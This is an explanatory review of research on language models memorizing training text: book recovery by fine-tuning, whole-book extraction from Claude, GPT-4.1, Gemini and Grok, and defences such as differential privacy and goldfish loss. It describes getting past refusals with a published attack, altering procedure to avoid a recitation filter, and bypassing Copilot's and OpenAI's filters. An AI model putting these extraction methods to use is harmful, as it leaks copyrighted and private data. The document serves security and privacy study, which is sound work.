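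Counting only long runs avoids most of this problem. On average, 77 percent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 words or more. Long runs therefore covered a little under 3 percent of an average book. For GPT-4o, they covered 69 percent of *Coraline* and 44 percent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. A run of 50 words is longer than the 50 tokens (about 38 words) that Nasr and colleagues required as evidence of copying. So the study is strong evidence that fine-tuning recovers large parts of some famous books, but only weak evidence that it recovers a third or a half of less famous ones.

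### Where the recovered text came from

GPT-4o's weights must already have encoded the 425 consecutive words of *The Handmaid's Tale* before fine-tuning, when the model answered the same summaries in its own words. The fine-tuning data, Murakami's novels, did not contain the passage, and the summary described its events in different words. Liu and colleagues found closely similar results with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, so the result is not peculiar to Murakami.

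Given a summary of one passage, the models also often reproduced a different passage from the same book. Such passages accounted for 40 percent of GPT-4o's copied runs longer than 20 words, 21 percent of Gemini's and 14 percent of DeepSeek's. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts. Reconstructing wording from a detailed summary would not explain why a model produced a scene from another chapter. The unexpected passages were 4.4 times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be among the tenth of the book most similar in meaning to the prompt. Liu and colleagues conclude that models link memorized passages by meaning, so that a description of one can trigger another.

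Researchers fine-tuned models on two more datasets to find out what brought the memorized text back, then tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, led to about as much copying as training on Murakami. Training on machine-written stories from the SimpleStories dataset raised coverage slightly and produced almost no long runs of copied text. Both datasets used the same task of expanding summaries, so learning the task was not enough to bring the text back.

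Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier exposure. The first stage of training almost certainly included Woolf's novels and could not have included the machine-written SimpleStories, and other research has found that further training on old material revives what a model learned alongside it. However, Woolf's prose also differs from SimpleStories in vocabulary, sentence length and literary style, so learning to write like a novelist might instead make a model continue novels. Fine-tuning on human-written literary fiction published after the models' training ended would separate the two explanations. The Woolf and SimpleStories controls also used only one test book, which was among the most heavily copied in the study.

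These findings hold regardless of how the models first encountered the books. Popular books had higher coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between coverage and the number of ratings on Goodreads, a book-review site, so some of the memorized text could come from quotations and excerpts online. The researchers searched for the 50 longest copied runs from each book in two web collections totaling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 90 percent of the runs longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only 13 percent had no match when the search ignored capitals and punctuation. All but one of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, two pirated collections. The researchers call this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models trained on complete books.

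### The same model at three stages

Researchers could not directly see what alignment had done to the commercial models, because their developers do not release the base versions. Meta publishes both the base and chat weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, so Liu and colleagues tested both versions on the same books.

The base model's coverage reached 92 percent, with copied stretches of up to 2,680 words. After Meta trained it into a chat model, coverage was between 10.5 and 24.5 percent depending on the book, with the lower end close to chance. Fine-tuning the chat model on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. The pattern was the same for two novels in French, although the fine-tuning text was all in English.

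This is the clearest evidence in these studies that alignment suppresses memorized text. Nasr and colleagues had to use a related model to infer what ChatGPT's base model had memorized. Here the researchers observed the copying before alignment, saw it nearly vanish afterward, and restored most of it with text that did not contain the books. They tested a small set of books on one family of models, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

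Fine-tuning on Murakami did not recover all of the text. Meta's later training may have erased some of it, or the fine-tuning may have only partly undone the suppression. Either would leave passages missing, so coverage after fine-tuning is not enough to tell which happened.

### What would count as removal

Removal requires more than a model's silence. An exact definition compares two models: M, from which a developer claims to have removed a passage x, and M₀, which the developer trained in the same way but without x or any near-verbatim copy of it. The developer has removed x if, for every prompt p and every further course of training F that does not contain x,

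P(x | p) under F(M) ≈ P(x | p) under F(M₀)

where F(M) is the model M after the further training F. Suppression is a much weaker condition. It requires only that M, without further training, give x a low probability on ordinary prompts. The chat version of Llama 3.1 came close to satisfying that condition for some books and failed the stronger one once the researchers fine-tuned it.

Nobody can try every prompt and every F, and training M₀ from scratch is impractical for a commercial model. A workable test would be to fine-tune the model on unrelated text and then run the matched comparison described earlier on the passages the developer claims to have removed. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, about 1 percent of those passages will pass the threshold if the removal worked. A much higher share would show that the text was still in the weights.

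Whether fine-tuning reveals memorized text depends heavily on the data used. If Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned the models only on synthetic stories, *The Handmaid's Tale* would have seemed almost absent from their weights, but fine-tuning on Woolf made them reproduce long passages of it. A negative result from one kind of fine-tuning is therefore little better as evidence that a text is absent than a negative result from an ordinary prompt. A convincing test has to include the kinds of further training that have recovered text from other models.

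Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues found that ordinary alignment had removed memorized text, but neither group tested a method designed to remove it. The closest thing to removal in the research described so far is the fading of the passages that Wei and colleagues planted only in the first quarter of training. At least 75 billion tokens of other text followed them, which fits the argument that assistant training is too short to cause much forgetting. Further training on unrelated text could help show whether these passages had disappeared from the weights or had only become too faint for the measurements to detect.

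## Extracting whole books from commercial models

Liu and colleagues recovered books in pieces by fine-tuning the models and describing each passage to them. Extracting a book from start to finish without that help is harder because the model has to keep producing the right text for tens of thousands of words. Researchers first managed it with an open-weight model, then tried it on four commercial products.

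### Which books an open model had memorized

Earlier research had mostly reported the average share of training text that a model reproduces. Copyright disputes usually concern a particular work, and an average reveals little about any one book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured extraction separately for each of 200 books on 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. The researchers drew half of the books at random and picked the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

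The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, which produced about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. For each passage, they computed the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50 under top-k sampling with k = 40. This required no text generation, because running a passage through the model once gives the probability of every token in it. A passage counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, or an average of one success per 1,000 attempts. A book's *extraction coverage* is the share of its characters that fall in the second half of at least one extracted passage.

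Llama 3.1 70B passed this test on only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3. But it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96 percent. The table gives the coverage of two books at stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
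|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B had memorized about 4 percent and Qwen 2.5 72B about 6 percent. The three models are similar in size, and their developers trained all of them on Books3, so neither a model's size nor a book's presence in the training data determines on its own how much of the book the model memorizes.

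Most of the models had memorized almost nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coverage on more of the books than any other model, but it still covered less than 2 percent of most books and more than 10 percent of many others. Some of the low figures reflect the short prompts. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. Coverage of other books stayed low at every prompt length.

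To check for false positives, the researchers ran the same test on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from a copyright notice and well-known quotations, no passage of the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, a trillion times below the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a model that Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced passages of the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech, both of which Ta-Nehisi Coates quotes in *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but it had probably learned them from web pages. A few memorized quotations are therefore poor evidence that a developer trained a model on the book that contains them.

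High coverage shows that a book's pieces are in the weights, but extracting them with this test would be impractical. Someone would need half of the book for prompts and wouldn't know which of up to 1,000 outputs was correct.

The researchers therefore tried to extract one continuous copy of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. They entered the first few words of chapter one and had the model continue in short steps, with only its own earlier output as context. They used beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate continuations at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their program supplied the next chapter heading.

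The output was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested. Beam search uses no randomness, so other researchers can check the result by running the same program.

### Copies with small differences

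The 200-book test accepted only exact copies, so a passage with "Mom" in place of "Mum" would have failed it. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows what this rule misses, using the sentence from *The Great Gatsby* that describes Tom and Daisy as careless people. Given the beginning of the sentence, Llama 1 13B was most likely to finish it with every word correct but an ellipsis in place of the final full stop. That version had a probability of 14.8 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for the exact text and 6.7 percent for a third version, two small edits away. A reader would recognize all three as Fitzgerald's sentence. Their probabilities add up to 35.8 percent, and other close variants bring the total to at least 71.6 percent.

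Such a total is hard to calculate because there are so many variants. Cooper and colleagues accepted any continuation within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even two replacements in a 50-token passage allow more than a trillion versions. Estimating the total by sampling would take about 100,000 outputs per passage when the probability is near the 0.1 percent threshold. They instead adapted beam search to collect the most probable continuations, and added up the probabilities of those within five edits. This takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples. It can miss some variants but never counts a wrong one, so the sum is a lower bound.

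This method produced the earlier figure of 2.57 percent for OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages. Without the allowance for small edits, the share would have been 1.42 percent.

Llama 2 70B could reproduce 4,324 of the passages tested from *The Great Gatsby*, but 1,606 of these counted only because small edits were allowed. For about 80 percent of the 1,606, the exact text had a probability of zero. Under top-k sampling, a single unlikely comma can make the exact passage impossible to produce while a version without the comma remains likely. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, only 76 passages depended on allowing small edits.

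### The attempt on four commercial products

Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't see token probabilities or choose beam search, and developers train these models to refuse requests for long copyrighted texts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could extract whole books anyway. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried 13 books on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. All but *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* were under copyright in the United States. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily.

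The first phase tested whether extraction looked feasible. The researchers split the opening sentence or two of a book, gave the model the first part and asked it to continue. They went on to the next phase only if the longest run of words that exactly matched the withheld part covered at least 60 percent of it. If they had withheld 20 words, for example, the model had to reproduce at least 12 in a row. They did not count such a short match as extraction.

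Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the request directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, and the researchers got past the refusals with a previously published attack. For *Harry Potter*, the attack took about 20 times as many attempts on GPT-4.1 as on Claude.

In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue. They stopped when the model refused or indicated that the book was over, when the service returned an error, or when they reached a limit on the number of requests. They supplied no summaries and no text from the book beyond its opening, so any other text in the output that matched the book had to come from the model.

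### Near-verbatim recall

The outputs were too long and too uneven for an exact comparison with the book. Ahmed and colleagues defined a measure called near-verbatim recall, which is the share of a book that appears in the output in long, nearly exact passages and in the right order. A program calculates it in three steps:

1. Find the runs of consecutive words that the book and the output share.
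2. Join neighbouring runs that are no more than two words apart, then discard any result shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs that are no more than ten words apart, then discard any result shorter than 100 words.

Runs can only be joined if the gap between them is about the same length in both texts, and the words in the gap never count as matches. If m is the number of matching words that remain and B is the number of words in the book, then

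near-verbatim recall = m / B

Suppose a story has 1,000 words and a model's output contains three stretches of it, far apart. In the first stretch, 90 words match, one word differs and another 60 match. The second step joins them into a passage with 150 matching words. In the second stretch, 70 words match, the next six are reworded and another 50 match. The gap is too wide for the second step, but the third step joins the two runs into a passage with 120 matching words. The third stretch has 80 matching words with nothing similar nearby, so the third step discards it. Near-verbatim recall is therefore 270 words out of 1,000, or 27 percent, although the three stretches contain 350 copied words.

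The 100-word minimum is well above the usual 50 tokens and far above the five-word runs behind the fine-tuning study's headline figures. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects to the use of such short runs. Cooper helped design near-verbatim recall and so has a stake in the comparison.

The stricter measure misses some copying because it counts a passage as missing if the model produced it out of order. It also ignores any other text in the output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 97.5 percent on *The Great Gatsby*, but its output repeated long passages and was not a clean copy.

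### What the models produced

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the second phase.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

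Gemini's longest passage was more than ten times the length of the longest string that Nasr and colleagues had extracted from ChatGPT.

The 4.0 percent recovered from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter. The model refused to continue at the end of that chapter, which is only weak evidence that it had not memorized the rest. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text from GPT-4.1 when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and persisted after refusals. That experiment also gave the model more of the book, so its results are not comparable with those in the table.

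Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94 percent of four books: *Frankenstein*, *The Great Gatsby*, and two that are in copyright in the United States, *Harry Potter* and *1984*. It reproduced at least 32 percent of three others. Its longest passage from *The Hobbit* was 8,835 words, compared with 1,816 for Grok 3, 571 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 205 for GPT-4.1.

Even a low percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. Grok 3's recall for George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* was 1.3 percent, or about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same book, although its output retold an early scene with the same characters and events. The researchers found such retellings in the output of all four models and did not count them as extraction. A model could learn a famous plot from reviews and fan sites without having memorized the novel. But copyright can protect more than exact wording, so the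 retellings may still matter in court.

### How far the results generalize

Most of the experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less. The near-complete copies all came from one model, and the researchers tested books that another model was known to have memorized. In the 200-book study, most titles had coverage below 2 percent even in Llama 3.1 70B. A randomly chosen novel would therefore probably yield much less than *Harry Potter* did, though nobody has tested this on these products.

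Press reports sometimes went further than the evidence. Heikkilä (2026) wrote in the *Financial Times* that the world's top AI models can generate near-verbatim copies of bestselling novels, but only Claude produced a nearly complete copy of any book in this study. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) reported that all four models had stored large portions of some books, but in the main experiments, extraction from GPT-4.1 never got beyond a first chapter.

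The figures do not give a fair ranking of the models, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each product to extract as much text as possible and mostly report the single run that recovered the most. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they tried several settings on *Harry Potter* and used the best one for every book. Gemini's 76.8 percent therefore comes from settings tuned on that novel, and other settings recovered more from some of the other books. The researchers warn against concluding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has memorized more than the others or that any of the four is safer. A comparison would need the same procedure for each model, many more books and repeated runs.

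Although Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with the initial request, in early experiments a Google filter against reciting copyrighted text still cut off its output after a number of requests. The researchers had to change their procedure to avoid this.

The control was *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. It failed the first phase on every model, as expected. But *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3, also failed on every model. Failing the first phase can therefore mean that a model never saw the book or that it saw the book without memorizing the opening. Because the control never reached the second phase, the experiment could not measure how much near-verbatim recall an unseen book would get there.

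The main evidence for memorization is therefore the length of the copied passages. A model that was not trained on a book will almost never produce even 50 consecutive tokens of it, as the tests on 2025 novels showed, and these outputs matched the books for thousands of words. The study is weaker evidence about short or borderline matches, because the control was a single book and the developers keep their training data secret. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding every passage under 100 words.

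### Cost, disclosure and newer models

Extracting *Harry Potter* from Claude cost far more than buying the book. A run on Claude often cost over $100 because long conversations are expensive there, while a run on Gemini usually cost less than $1. The expense limited how many books the researchers could test. It also affects whether a model's output could replace sales of the original, which Cooper treats as a separate question from whether the model has memorized the text. Cooper and colleagues had already noted in the 200-book study that there are "easier and more effective ways to pirate a book".

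The costs also matter for claims about safeguards. Google's product reproduced three quarters of a novel for $2.44, and nobody had to get past a refusal. Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain a copy of memorized works, and they may also consider how much effort extraction takes. A developer can argue more strongly that the user is responsible if the user needed hundreds of attempts to get past refusals.

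Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on September 9, 2025, and gave them 90 days before publication. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. The paper mentions no reply from xAI and no response to the findings from any company. On November 29, the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's user interface. When the 90 days ended on December 9, their procedure still worked on some of the systems. They published in January 2026.

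No published study appears to have tested whole-book extraction on later models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The other recent studies, including the fine-tuning study, also used older models. RECAP, a Carnegie Mellon project that reconstructed copyrighted text, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, according to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word*. Newer models may have memorized more, since larger models generally do, or their developers may have improved the safeguards, but results on older models can't establish either.

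## What patches, filters and changes to training prevent

Developers can try to prevent a model from copying its training data before, during or after training. Cleaning the data and changing the training method affect what the weights encode. Refusals and filters, the safeguards most outside researchers have encountered in commercial products, mainly affect what users see.

### Removing duplicates before training

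Models seldom reproduce text that occurred only a few times in their training data, so removing repeated documents (deduplication) should reduce memorization. The Pythia models allow a direct test because their developers trained versions of each model on the Pile with and without deduplication. Nasr and colleagues generated one billion tokens from each version with the attack they used on the other open models. The projected total is their estimate of how many different copied strings they would find with unlimited output.

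| Model | Share of output copied | Distinct 50-token strings | Projected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

Deduplication lowered the projected total by 5 percent for the smaller model and by only 190 strings for the larger one. The projection method is known to underestimate, so even the 5 percent difference may not be real. Copied text made up a larger share of the output of both deduplicated models, and the researchers could not explain why.

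They attribute the weak effect to coarse deduplication. A search for duplicate documents would miss, for example, a software licence that appears at the top of thousands of otherwise different files. Finer methods might remove such passages, but a model could still memorize a text that appears in the data only once.

### Limiting the influence of each passage

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one item in a dataset has little effect on the result of a computation. For a language model, this means that training with a particular passage produces nearly the same range of possible models as training without it, so an attacker can learn little from the model that they couldn't have learned if the passage had been left out.

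Let D be the training set, D′ the same set with one passage blanked out, and A the training procedure, which includes random noise. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

In differential privacy, smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters trained from the start with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. At release, it was the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy.

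Suppose a phone number occurs in just one of VaultGemma's training sequences, and an attacker would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of extracting it from a model trained without that sequence. Since e² is about 7.4, the attacker's chance against VaultGemma is at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one in a billion. This limit applies to every prompt. It also holds after fine-tuning on data that does not contain the number, because later processing cannot weaken a differential privacy guarantee.

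Google limited how much VaultGemma could learn from any single sequence by changing how it processed each batch of training text. Ordinary training combines the weight adjustments from all the sequences in a batch, and one unusual sequence can have a large effect. For VaultGemma, Google calculated each sequence's adjustment separately and shrank any that exceeded a fixed size. It then added random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.61 times that size. The noise can hide one sequence's contribution, but it is much smaller than the combined effect of a thousand sequences that push the weights in the same direction. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences on average, so the model could still learn common patterns.

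The guarantee weakens quickly when text repeats, because it treats every copy as a separate sequence. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources contributed each document fewer than three times. If the phone number occurred in seven sequences, applying the inequality seven times would multiply the attacker's original chance by e¹⁴, about 1.2 million. Including the growth in δ, the upper limit on the attacker's chance would rise to about one in 7,000, though the true chance could be far lower. For text that occurs on hundreds of web pages, the formula gives no useful limit. Differential privacy therefore works best after thorough deduplication.

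The researchers also tested the finished model by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50, allowing edits of up to 10 percent. They detected no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model they compared had some. This test of discoverable memorization can miss text that other prompts would bring out, but here it supplements a guarantee that covers all prompts.

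Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. The table gives its benchmark scores in percent, alongside those of a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy and those of GPT-2 from 2019.

| Model | Easy science questions (ARC-E) | Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.78 | 39.09 | 11.24 |
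| Gemma 3 1B | 71.34 | 61.04 | 39.75 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.10 | 47.91 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so the noise added in private training may not account for the whole performance gap. The especially low trivia score is unsurprising, because a fact that few pages mention is hard to distinguish from a private detail during training.

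Some developers apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning a pretrained model on sensitive data. This protects the fine-tuning data but not text the model memorized earlier. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

### Skipping some tokens during training

A method that needs less computation aims to prevent long word-for-word copying, but it has no formal guarantee. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans et al., 2024) introduced the goldfish loss, which leaves a fraction of the tokens out of the loss calculation. The model still receives these tokens as context for later ones, but training does not raise their probabilities. If the model later begins to generate the passage, it must predict each omitted token from patterns learned elsewhere, and a wrong prediction can lead the output away from the original.

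The skipped tokens must be the same each time a passage recurs, or the model will learn from one copy what it missed in another. The software therefore runs the preceding tokens through a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same input, and uses that number to decide whether to skip the next token.

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a training method that skips 2 percent of tokens, using the previous 50 tokens to decide whether to skip each one. Suppose a model gives every learned token of a passage a probability of 0.99 and every skipped token 0.3. It would reproduce a 50-token passage with one skipped token word for word 18 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without skipping. For a 500-token passage with ten skipped tokens, the probability falls from 0.66 percent to about four in 100 million.

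Xu and colleagues tested this 2 percent setting by inserting book excerpts into the training data up to 128 times. They measured how closely the model's output matched the excerpts with Rouge-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. After 128 repetitions, their 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most excerpts with ordinary training and below 0.4 with the goldfish loss. If the goldfish-trained model had missed only the skipped tokens, it would still have scored about 0.98, so it must have failed to reproduce much of the remaining text too. The two training methods produced models with comparable benchmark scores.

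The amount of extra training depends on what share of the tokens the developer skips. In one comparison by Hans and colleagues, the model needed 26.7 billion tokens of input to learn from as many tokens as an ordinary model given 20 billion, which implies that it skipped a quarter of its input. Skipping 2 percent would require only about 2 percent more text.

The tests used exact repeats, which suit the method well. If a web copy differs by one comma, the hash changes for each of the next 50 tokens, so the model may learn from that copy the token it skipped in the original. Contact details are also short, and one that takes up ten tokens has about an 82 percent chance (0.98¹⁰) of containing no skipped token. The 2 percent setting is therefore much better suited to keeping a model from copying book chapters than from leaking phone numbers.

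### Refusal and unlearning

Safety training can reduce measured copying to zero while leaving memorized text in the weights. In the peer-reviewed version of their study, Nasr and colleagues prompted Llama 2 70B with 1,000 short pieces of Wikipedia text. Copied text made up 4.11 percent of the base model's output and none of the chat model's. After they fine-tuned the chat model on 1,000 memorized passages extracted from ChatGPT, copied text from outside those passages made up 1.44 percent of its output. GPT-4 went from 0.60 to 11.35 percent after the same fine-tuning, which cost about $30.

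Unlearning is further training intended to make a model forget particular text, ideally so that it behaves as if it had never trained on that text. The developer needs to know which passages to target. Lowering the probability of one wording may leave close variants, or later parts of the passage, easy to reproduce. With unlearning, too, a developer could mistake suppressed text for removed text. *Apertus* discusses the limitations of methods applied after training, and its developers chose to intervene during pretraining instead.

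### Filters that look for exact copies

A filter can compare a model's output with the training data and block any match. In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot offered a setting that blocked suggestions sharing roughly 150 characters with public code. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested this setting on a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. Given the function's opening lines, Copilot stopped before completing it. When the researchers translated the variable names into French, Copilot wrote out the rest using the French names, so its output no longer matched the stored text.

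Copilot's output also got past the filter without that change to the prompt. When the researchers entered text that occurs many times in the Pile, Copilot sometimes continued it with a copy that had different capitalization, altered spacing or a small mistake. The researchers shared the paper with GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it.

GitHub had not published how its filter worked, so Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter one for GPT-Neo. Before the model outputs a token, their program checks whether that token would complete a ten-token string on a stored list. If it would, the program sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. The list contains every ten-token string that occurs at least ten times in the Pile, and takes up 1.6 gigabytes. The program never misses a listed string, but because it stores the list in a compact index, it occasionally blocks a string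 that isn't listed.

Even a filter that works perfectly in this sense allows near-verbatim copies. Suppose a model has memorized a 50-token passage, and the filter forces it to change every tenth token, perhaps by writing "&" for "and" or misspelling a word. No ten consecutive tokens match the original, but 45 of the 50 are unchanged, and most readers would call the result a copy.

In the experiments, the filter greatly reduced the similarity between GPT-Neo's output and the original passages, including for larger models and heavily repeated text. Some outputs were still close copies, often lists of numbers. In 0.16 percent of cases, the filtered output was noticeably closer to the original than the unfiltered output.

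How much an exact-match filter misses depends on the model and the text. Ippolito and colleagues, testing without a filter, found up to twice as many memorized passages when they counted near-verbatim copies as well as exact ones. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a much larger gap, with approximate copies about 24 times as common as exact ones on average. The studies define near-copies differently, and Ippolito and colleagues deliberately included many heavily repeated passages, which models are more likely to reproduce exactly.

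A looser filter would catch more copies but also block more original text. Ippolito and colleagues point out that their own similarity threshold can miss copies and flag original text, and that nobody can list every style in which a model might restate a passage. A filter like Copilot's would also let through an exact copy of private details such as a name with a phone number, because they are much shorter than 150 characters.

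### What OpenAI blocked after the 2023 disclosure

Nasr and colleagues reported the divergence attack to OpenAI in August 2023 and worked with the company on a fix. On December 4, a few days after they published, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* (2023) reported that ChatGPT now flagged requests to repeat a word forever as a breach of its terms and content policy.

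Reporters who tried it got different results. Mezha.Media reported that ChatGPT repeated "computer" several dozen times before a warning appeared. When Business Insider tried the same word, ChatGPT refused, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why*. Business Today (2023) found that ChatGPT would not repeat "chill" even 100 times. It also noted that OpenAI's rules, last updated in March, did not specifically forbid asking for endless repetition. The terms did restrict automated extraction of data, according to *ChatGPT Warn Users When Using 'Trick' to Repeat Words Forever* (2023), but that clause affects researchers' legal position more than what the model can output.

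The patch's effect also depended on how users reached the model. For The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter tested GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, where it repeated the word endlessly without leaking anything. GPT-4 blocked the request. Through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, GPT-3.5 still switched from repeating the word to producing random text. The reporter could not confirm that any of this text was training data, so the test shows only that the model could still diverge on Azure, not that it still leaked training data.

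Security engineers at Dropbox, which used OpenAI's models in its own products, then found a gap in the filter. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports that by January 2024 OpenAI was rejecting prompts that repeated a single token many times, but prompts that repeated certain two-token phrases still worked. GPT-3.5 responded with text from a programming tool's online manual, including exact runs of 43 and 37 tokens. Each run is shorter than the usual 50-token standard, but several runs from one page are unlikely to be a coincidence. GPT-4 produced a nearly exact passage from the Book of Genesis.

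These results revise two earlier findings. Nasr and colleagues had found that ChatGPT never diverged when asked to repeat a word of two or more tokens, and that their attack failed on GPT-4. The Dropbox engineers put the repetitions into the prompt instead of asking the model to produce them, so those negative results apply only to the prompts Nasr and colleagues tried. The success with two-token phrases also counts against the simplest version of Yona and colleagues' explanation, in which only a single repeated token returns a model to the start of a document.

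Breitenbach and Wood reported the problem on January 24, and OpenAI confirmed it. By January 29, the engineers had observed that the filter also rejected repeated phrases.

### Exploits and vulnerabilities

In software security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a system, and an exploit is a way of using that weakness to cause harm. If a website inserts whatever visitors type into its database commands, that is a vulnerability, and an input that deletes the customer records is an exploit. Blocking that input stops one attack, but an attacker can write another until the developers change how the site handles input.

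The repeated-word prompt was the exploit used against ChatGPT. SecurityWeek's *Simple Attack Allowed Extraction of ChatGPT Training Data* quotes the researchers as saying that the underlying vulnerabilities are that language models diverge and memorize training data. OpenAI's prompt filter changed neither of these vulnerabilities. About six weeks after the researchers published, the Dropbox engineers were still extracting text by making the models diverge in a slightly different way. Nasr and colleagues' fine-tuning attack did not need divergence.

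A patch stops people from copying a published method and makes a new one harder to find. But its success is evidence only about the prompts it blocks.

### Claims about the model and claims about the product

Of these defences, only differential privacy provides a guarantee about the model that holds for every prompt and after any later training on other data. This guarantee closely resembles the strict definition of removal, which compares a model with one that never trained on the text. A developer who relies on it should state ε, δ and the protected unit, because "trained with differential privacy" could mean protecting a short sequence, a whole document or only the fine-tuning data.

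Deduplication and the goldfish loss also change what the model learns. A particular test can show that a model trained with one of these methods copied less than an otherwise identical model. To measure how much either model memorized, a developer would have to test the base model with varied prompts, count near-verbatim copies and compare the results with those for unseen text.

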